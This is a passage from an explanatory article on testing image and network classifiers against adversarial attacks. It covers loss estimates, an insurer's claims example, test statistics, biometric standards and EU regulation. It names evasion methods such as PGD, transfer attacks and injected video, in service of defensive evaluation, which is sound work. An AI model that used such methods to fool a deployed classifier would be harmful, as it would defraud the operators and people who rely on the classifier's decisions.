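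Human error is a fair baseline, but a classifier can pose a greater risk than people with the same error rate. Suppose that a fake has a 30% chance of deceiving any one radiologist, independently of the others, and that 1,000 hospitals each have a different radiologist. A fraudster who sends the fake to all of them deceives about 300. If the hospitals all use the same classifier, with the same 30% error rate on such fakes, the fraudster can test several fakes on a copy of it, pick one that works and deceive all 1,000. Changing every pixel by 0.02 can also change a classifier's diagnosis, but not a person's. A comparison with human performance therefore has to include attacks designed for the classifier as well as those that deceive people.

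The other objection is that refusing to use an imperfect classifier also harms people. According to the 2019 article, holding back vulnerable medical algorithms until they are resilient might do more harm than good, because they could improve care for millions and adequate resilience was not close. Making a classifier more robust can also lead to deaths if it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people and adversarial training lowers accuracy by one percentage point, causing 100 more wrong results. If the training reduces attackers' success rate from 90% to 50%, it prevents 0.4 errors per attack. If all errors are equally harmful, the training helps only when there are more than 250 attacks, or more than one for every 40 patients.

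Attacks at that rate seem very unlikely against a tool that advises a patient's own doctor, so the objection succeeds there. It is much weaker for a classifier that decides which operations an insurer will pay for, because the people who submit the images gain from a particular answer. A hospital could use a network to advise its doctors while an insurer declined to use the same network to decide claims.

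The objection is also no reason to skip testing. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) writes that hospitals deploy clinical models without formal adversarial tests because they lack time, software or expertise. An AI agent in the study ran a set of security tests on clinical models 18 times for $8 in total. The tests were simple and nobody has independently validated the scoring scheme, so a good score would be little evidence that a model is robust. A bad score could still stop a hospital from relying on a model that fails easily.

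### When expected loss is the wrong measure

The expected loss is only as accurate as the estimate of A. The shop's expected loss is $9,000 if it expects 20 attacks and $9 million if it expects 20,000. Past records may not help, because the number of attacks depends on the classifier's weakness, and attackers copy methods that work. An operator with no sound estimate can calculate the loss for the largest plausible number of attacks and decide whether it could bear that loss.

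Expected loss also doesn't show whether a loss would be ruinous. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has an expected loss of $1,000, the same as a certain loss of $1,000. A company with $10 million can absorb a $1,000 loss but would not survive losing $1 billion. The danger grows with repetition, since an independent 1% risk of ruin each year becomes a 63% risk over a century. Savings in the good years can't offset a loss that ends the business, and the same reasoning applies to deaths.

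The total expected loss can also be low because few people bear the harm or because the operator doesn't count some of them, such as the shop's 9,000 honest customers. Including their losses corrects the total, but it doesn't settle whether the shop may impose those losses to save money. The law may also forbid some errors whatever the average loss. Expected loss is still a good guide for photo tags and most spam, where the harm is small, widely spread and easy to reverse.

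## Robustness evaluation before deployment

The loss formula needs a figure for the share of attackers who succeed. Before release, an operator can get one only by having people attack the classifier. Suppose that an insurer wants a classifier to approve claims for car damage from customers' photographs. It expects 500 manipulated claims a month, worth $800 each, and is willing to lose up to $20,000 a month to them. The tolerable success rate is

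$20,000 / (500 × $800) = 5%.

The insurer should write this limit down before anyone runs a test. Otherwise, a team that has worked on the classifier for a year and then measures 9% will easily find reasons why the limit should have been 10%.

### The order of the tests

An evaluation starts with the threat model, which determines which attacks the results cover. Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to approve car damage claims from photographs. A fraudster wants payment for an intact car, or for worse damage than the car has. Fraudsters don't have the classifier's weights, but they learn whether each claim succeeds and can collect photographs of damaged cars to train a surrogate model. They can edit the file, stick a printed scratch on a door or send a picture of someone else's car. Nobody looks at the picture before the insurer pays, so the changes can be conspicuous, and a perturbation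 budget of 8/255 would exclude most conspicuous changes. If the insurer accepts three photographs per claim, an attack succeeds when any of the three wins approval. Assuming the tries are independent, limiting the attack success rate to 5% per claim means limiting it to about 1.7% per photograph.

The tester then measures clean accuracy on ordinary claims that staff have already decided. A classifier that does poorly can be rejected without further testing, but one that does well may still be vulnerable to attack. The tester also sets the approval threshold now and keeps it for every later test. Otherwise the insurer could use a lenient threshold to report few wrongly refused customers and a strict one to report few successful attacks. The tested model should be the version that will run in the product. Vassilev and colleagues point out that storing a model's weights with less precision,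 so that it runs on a phone, can add weaknesses to those of the original.

Standard attacks come next because they take little effort to run. The tester states how much computation and how many queries each attack gets. For example, the tester might run PGD for 1,000 steps from five random starts, run Square Attack with 5,000 queries, transfer examples from three surrogates, and submit 200 claims with photographs that staff have altered by hand. If the attacks often succeed, the classifier can't be relied on alone. A low success rate shows only that the classifier resists these attacks at this level of effort, and only if the results show none of the warning signs of a faulty test.

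*Auto-ART* recommends a quick check for gradient masking before running slower attacks, and reporting robustness to the worst kind of change alongside the average across kinds. On CIFAR-10 models, average robustness was 23.5 percentage points higher than worst-case robustness, though some of the perturbation budgets were far larger than those used in training. Fraudsters will use whichever kind of change works best, so the insurer should compare the worst-case figure with its 5%.

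People who did not build the defence then attack it with full knowledge of how it works. Vassilev and colleagues advise researchers to try to break the defences they propose, but the re-tests described earlier suggest that developers' own attempts are often too weak, so the insurer should also hire outsiders. It should give them the code, the weights and an incentive, such as a fee for each fake that wins approval. One working attack shows that the defence is not secure. If two specialists each spend four weeks and find nothing, the insurer has some evidence that an attack takes more than eight weeks of skilled work. At $5,000 a week, that is $40,000, which a fraud ring could recover with 50 successful claims. A certificate would remove the need to search for changes within its limit, but it wouldn't cover a picture of another car.

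Finally, the testers send manipulated claims through the whole system, including the upload page, file compression, checks for duplicates and payment rules. This can rule out attacks that work in the laboratory but fail in the full system, for example because they don't survive compression. It can also reveal ways around the classifier. If the payment software approves a claim whenever the classifier takes too long to answer, an attacker may have more success uploading an enormous file than crafting an adversarial example.

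The insurer can then compare the results with its limit and decide. According to Vassilev and colleagues, testing before release can close many routes of attack and make others too difficult for many attackers, but organisations may need further measures when they trust a model with high-stakes decisions. They don't recommend a specific tolerable level of risk, because it depends on how the model is used.

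### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

If a classifier fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a classifier passes all 3,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A classifier with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once. Checking the insurer's limit of 5% takes far fewer tests, 59 attacks if none succeed or 93 if one does.

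The tests have to be independent. Suppose the testers altered 30 photographs in 100 ways each, and each photograph fools the classifier either under every alteration or under none. The 3,000 tests then give only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5%.

The 0.1% limit also requires that inputs after release come from the same source as the test inputs. Suppose that one random alteration in 10,000 fools the classifier. A test of 3,000 random alterations has a 74% chance of finding none that do. But a fraudster who tries 30,000 on a private copy of the classifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and needs to submit only that one. Using gradients would usually make the search much faster. The limit therefore applies to random alterations, not to how often a fraudster who searches will succeed.

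The insurer can apply the same statistics to attackers only if it counts each complete attack, including the search, as one test. Even then, the limit applies only to attackers no more skilled or persistent than the testers.

### Options after a bad result

Suppose the testers get 80 of 200 manipulated claims approved, a success rate of 40%. Allowing for sampling error, the range is about 33% to 47%, so the true rate is almost certainly far above 5%. The table compares the insurer's options, assuming that retraining would halve the success rate and that a person would catch 80% of the manipulated claims the classifier approves.

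| Option | Manipulated claims paid | Loss per claim paid | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy unchanged | 200 | $800 | $160,000 |
| Retrain | 100 | $800 | $80,000 |
| Have a person check every approval | 40 | $800 | $32,000 |
| Cap automatic payments at $100 | 200 | $100 | $20,000 |
| Do not deploy | 0 | – | $0 from the classifier |

Retraining alone would have to cut the success rate to an eighth of its present value, and the insurer would need to repeat the adaptive attacks to check whether it had. Human review alone would have to catch 87.5% of the fakes. A reviewer would easily spot an intact bumper with a few altered pixels, but might miss a convincing picture of a dent. If the classifier approves 20,000 claims a month and each check costs $2.50 in staff time, review would also cost $50,000 a month. Combining retraining with review would reduce the fraud loss to $16,000, provided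 that reviewers caught the fakes that fool the new model as often as those that fool the current one.

With the cap, the insurer pays up to $100 at once and the rest only after a garage has seen the car. This keeps the loss within the $20,000 ceiling without improving the classifier, but leaves no margin. If the true success rate is 47%, the loss is $23,500, and the cap would have to drop to $85. A cap of $40 would meet the ceiling even if all 500 attacks succeeded. Fraudsters might respond by sending more and smaller claims, so the insurer should also limit the total it pays each customer automatically.

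If the insurer doesn't deploy the classifier, it avoids this loss but keeps the costs and fraud of the current process. If honest customers value a quick $100, the cap is the best option in the table, because it limits the damage from attacks that the testers did not find. If they don't, the insurer has little reason to deploy the classifier yet.

### Testing face and fingerprint systems with fakes

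Makers of face and fingerprint readers have an established way to test them against deception. In a presentation attack, someone tries to fool the reader, for example by holding a mask up to a camera or pressing a moulded fingerprint onto a sensor. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), describes how to test for such attacks and report the results. Testers group fakes made by the same method into a type and rate each type separately.

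An example in the standard shows why. Testers present each of ten types of fake 100 times to two systems. The first system detects every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second detects 85% of each type. The first has the higher average but is worse for security, because an attacker who learns about the tenth type can get in every time. The first system would be the better choice only if something else prevented attackers from using that type.

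The standard also acknowledges that the error rates generalise poorly. Fake fingerprints differ in material, thickness, moisture and manufacture, so it is easy to define tens of thousands of types. Proper statistics would require hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results would still not apply to a new material. A more experienced tester may also succeed more often with the same type, so two laboratories may get different results.

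ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out test methods, and other organisations choose the pass marks. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for passwordless login, certifies products that accredited laboratories have tested. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) calls for 14 types of fake and 15 test subjects. To pass, a component such as a fingerprint reader may accept at most 15% of the fakes of each type at the lower certification levels and 7% at the higher ones. Software that compares a selfie with an identity document may accept at most 7% of each type and fewer than 4% overall. The vendor's threshold stays fixed during testing.

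At the first level for selfie checks, the vendor must also provide evidence that the software accepts no more than one in 10,000 strangers who make no effort to deceive it. The 7% limit for fakes is 700 times as high. FIDO notes that the rate for strangers does not indicate how well the software resists a dedicated attack.

So a certified product may still be fairly easy to fool. FIDO limits selfie checks to five tries in use, but recommends that laboratories switch the limit off for testing. If a fake has a 7% chance of passing on each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 30% chance of passing within five tries. Fifteen people are also a small sample. If a type of fake worked on none of them, and success depended only on the person, it could still work on up to 18% of people, with 95% confidence.

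These laboratory tests cover only fakes shown to the sensor. An attacker may also be able to bypass the camera and feed a doctored video straight into the software, which would preserve pixel changes too small for a camera to record reliably. For these injection attacks, the FIDO rules require the laboratory to check only the vendor's documents. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that NIST's newest identity guidelines require detection of injection attacks, and that the Kantara Initiative has extended its certification programme to match.

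### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring and medical devices. The provision that covers adversarial examples, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum accuracy or maximum attack success rate. It leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

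These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The car insurer would probably not be covered, because the Act's entry on insurance concerns life and health policies.

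The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect the Act's terms with machine-learning research so that future standards and benchmarks can use both. Until such standards exist, a developer has to argue that a given success rate is "appropriate" without an official figure for comparison.

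US guidance on medical devices does not give a figure either. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) January 2025 draft guidance on devices with AI lists model evasion among the security threats that manufacturers should consider. Neither FDA guidance nor the NIST vocabulary by Vassilev and colleagues is binding.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to assess neural networks with formal methods, the techniques used to prove robustness. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, developers derive requirements from the hazards of the particular vehicle. Neither document sets a general pass mark for resistance to attack. Among all these documents, only FIDO's certification rules set numerical limits on successful attacks.

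The lack of a universal limit is partly reasonable, since 5% suits this insurer but would be far too high for a car's brakes. FIDO was able to set limits because its products do similar jobs and laboratories can test them all with the same fakes. A regulator could still require each developer to publish its own limit, the attacks it tested and the results.

### Retraining and monitoring after release

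Test results go out of date when the system changes. ISO/IEC 30107-3 warns that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. An operator should therefore repeat the evaluation after changing the model, the threshold or the software around it. Results also go out of date when attacks improve, so the operator needs to repeat the adaptive tests even if the system has not changed.

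An obvious response to a new attack is to retrain the classifier on examples of it. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026), in *NetGuise*, tested how much this helps. Their classifier identifies the application behind an encrypted internet connection from the size, direction and timing of the first 30 packets. A censor might use such a classifier to block certain applications. The attacker is someone trying to evade censorship, who can enlarge or delay packets but can't shrink them or send them early. An attack succeeds if the classifier mistakes a blocked application for one particular allowed application.

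In each round, the researchers retrained the classifier on its original data plus an equal number of altered connections with their correct labels, then retrained the attacker against the new classifier. Over four rounds, the attack success rate fell from 82.4% to 62.8%, 52.4%, 46.8% and 43.5%. Retraining removed a little under half of the successful attacks, but the drop shrank each round, from 19.6 percentage points to 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3. If the drops kept shrinking at about the same pace, the success rate would level off at around 39%. Retraining worked better against two older attacks, whose success rates fell from about 60% to about 17%.

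The 43.5% probably overstates what a live attacker could achieve, because the attacker in this test saw all 30 packets before altering the first. When the attacker had to alter each packet without seeing later ones, the average success rate was 33.2% on the same data and 5.6% on another dataset, even without retraining the classifier. Each round of retraining also used only the latest altered connections, which put the defender at a disadvantage.

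Giving the classifier more information worked better than four rounds of retraining. When it read 100 packets instead of 30, the attack's success rate fell to 26.1%, with no loss of performance on unaltered traffic. But this was not an adaptive test, because the attacker still altered only the first 30 packets. An attacker who knew about the change could alter the later packets too. Using only the direction of the packets, which the attacker could not change, cut the success rate to 2.7%, but it also lowered the classifier's F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) on unaltered traffic from 97.2% to 41.5%.

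Operators also have to watch for attacks that succeed after release, and small random checks are poor at finding them. Suppose the insurer has met its 5% limit on attack success, so 25 manipulated claims get through each month among 20,000 approvals. If staff fully investigate 200 approvals chosen at random, they have a 22% chance of including at least one of the 25. They would need to investigate about 2,260 to have a 95% chance. If a new attack raised the success rate to 40%, 200 manipulated claims would get through, and a sample of 200 approvals would have an 87% chance of including at least one. Random checks can therefore reveal a large drop in robustness but will often miss a small one. The insurer can improve its chances by also checking claims that resemble known frauds or come from linked accounts.

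An evaluation can be worth its cost even if its results soon go out of date. In the insurer's case, the tests led to a cap that reduced the expected loss from $160,000 to $20,000 a month, so a $100,000 evaluation would pay for itself within the first month. The insurer can also lower the cap on the day it discovers a new attack, while retraining and re-testing the classifier may take weeks.
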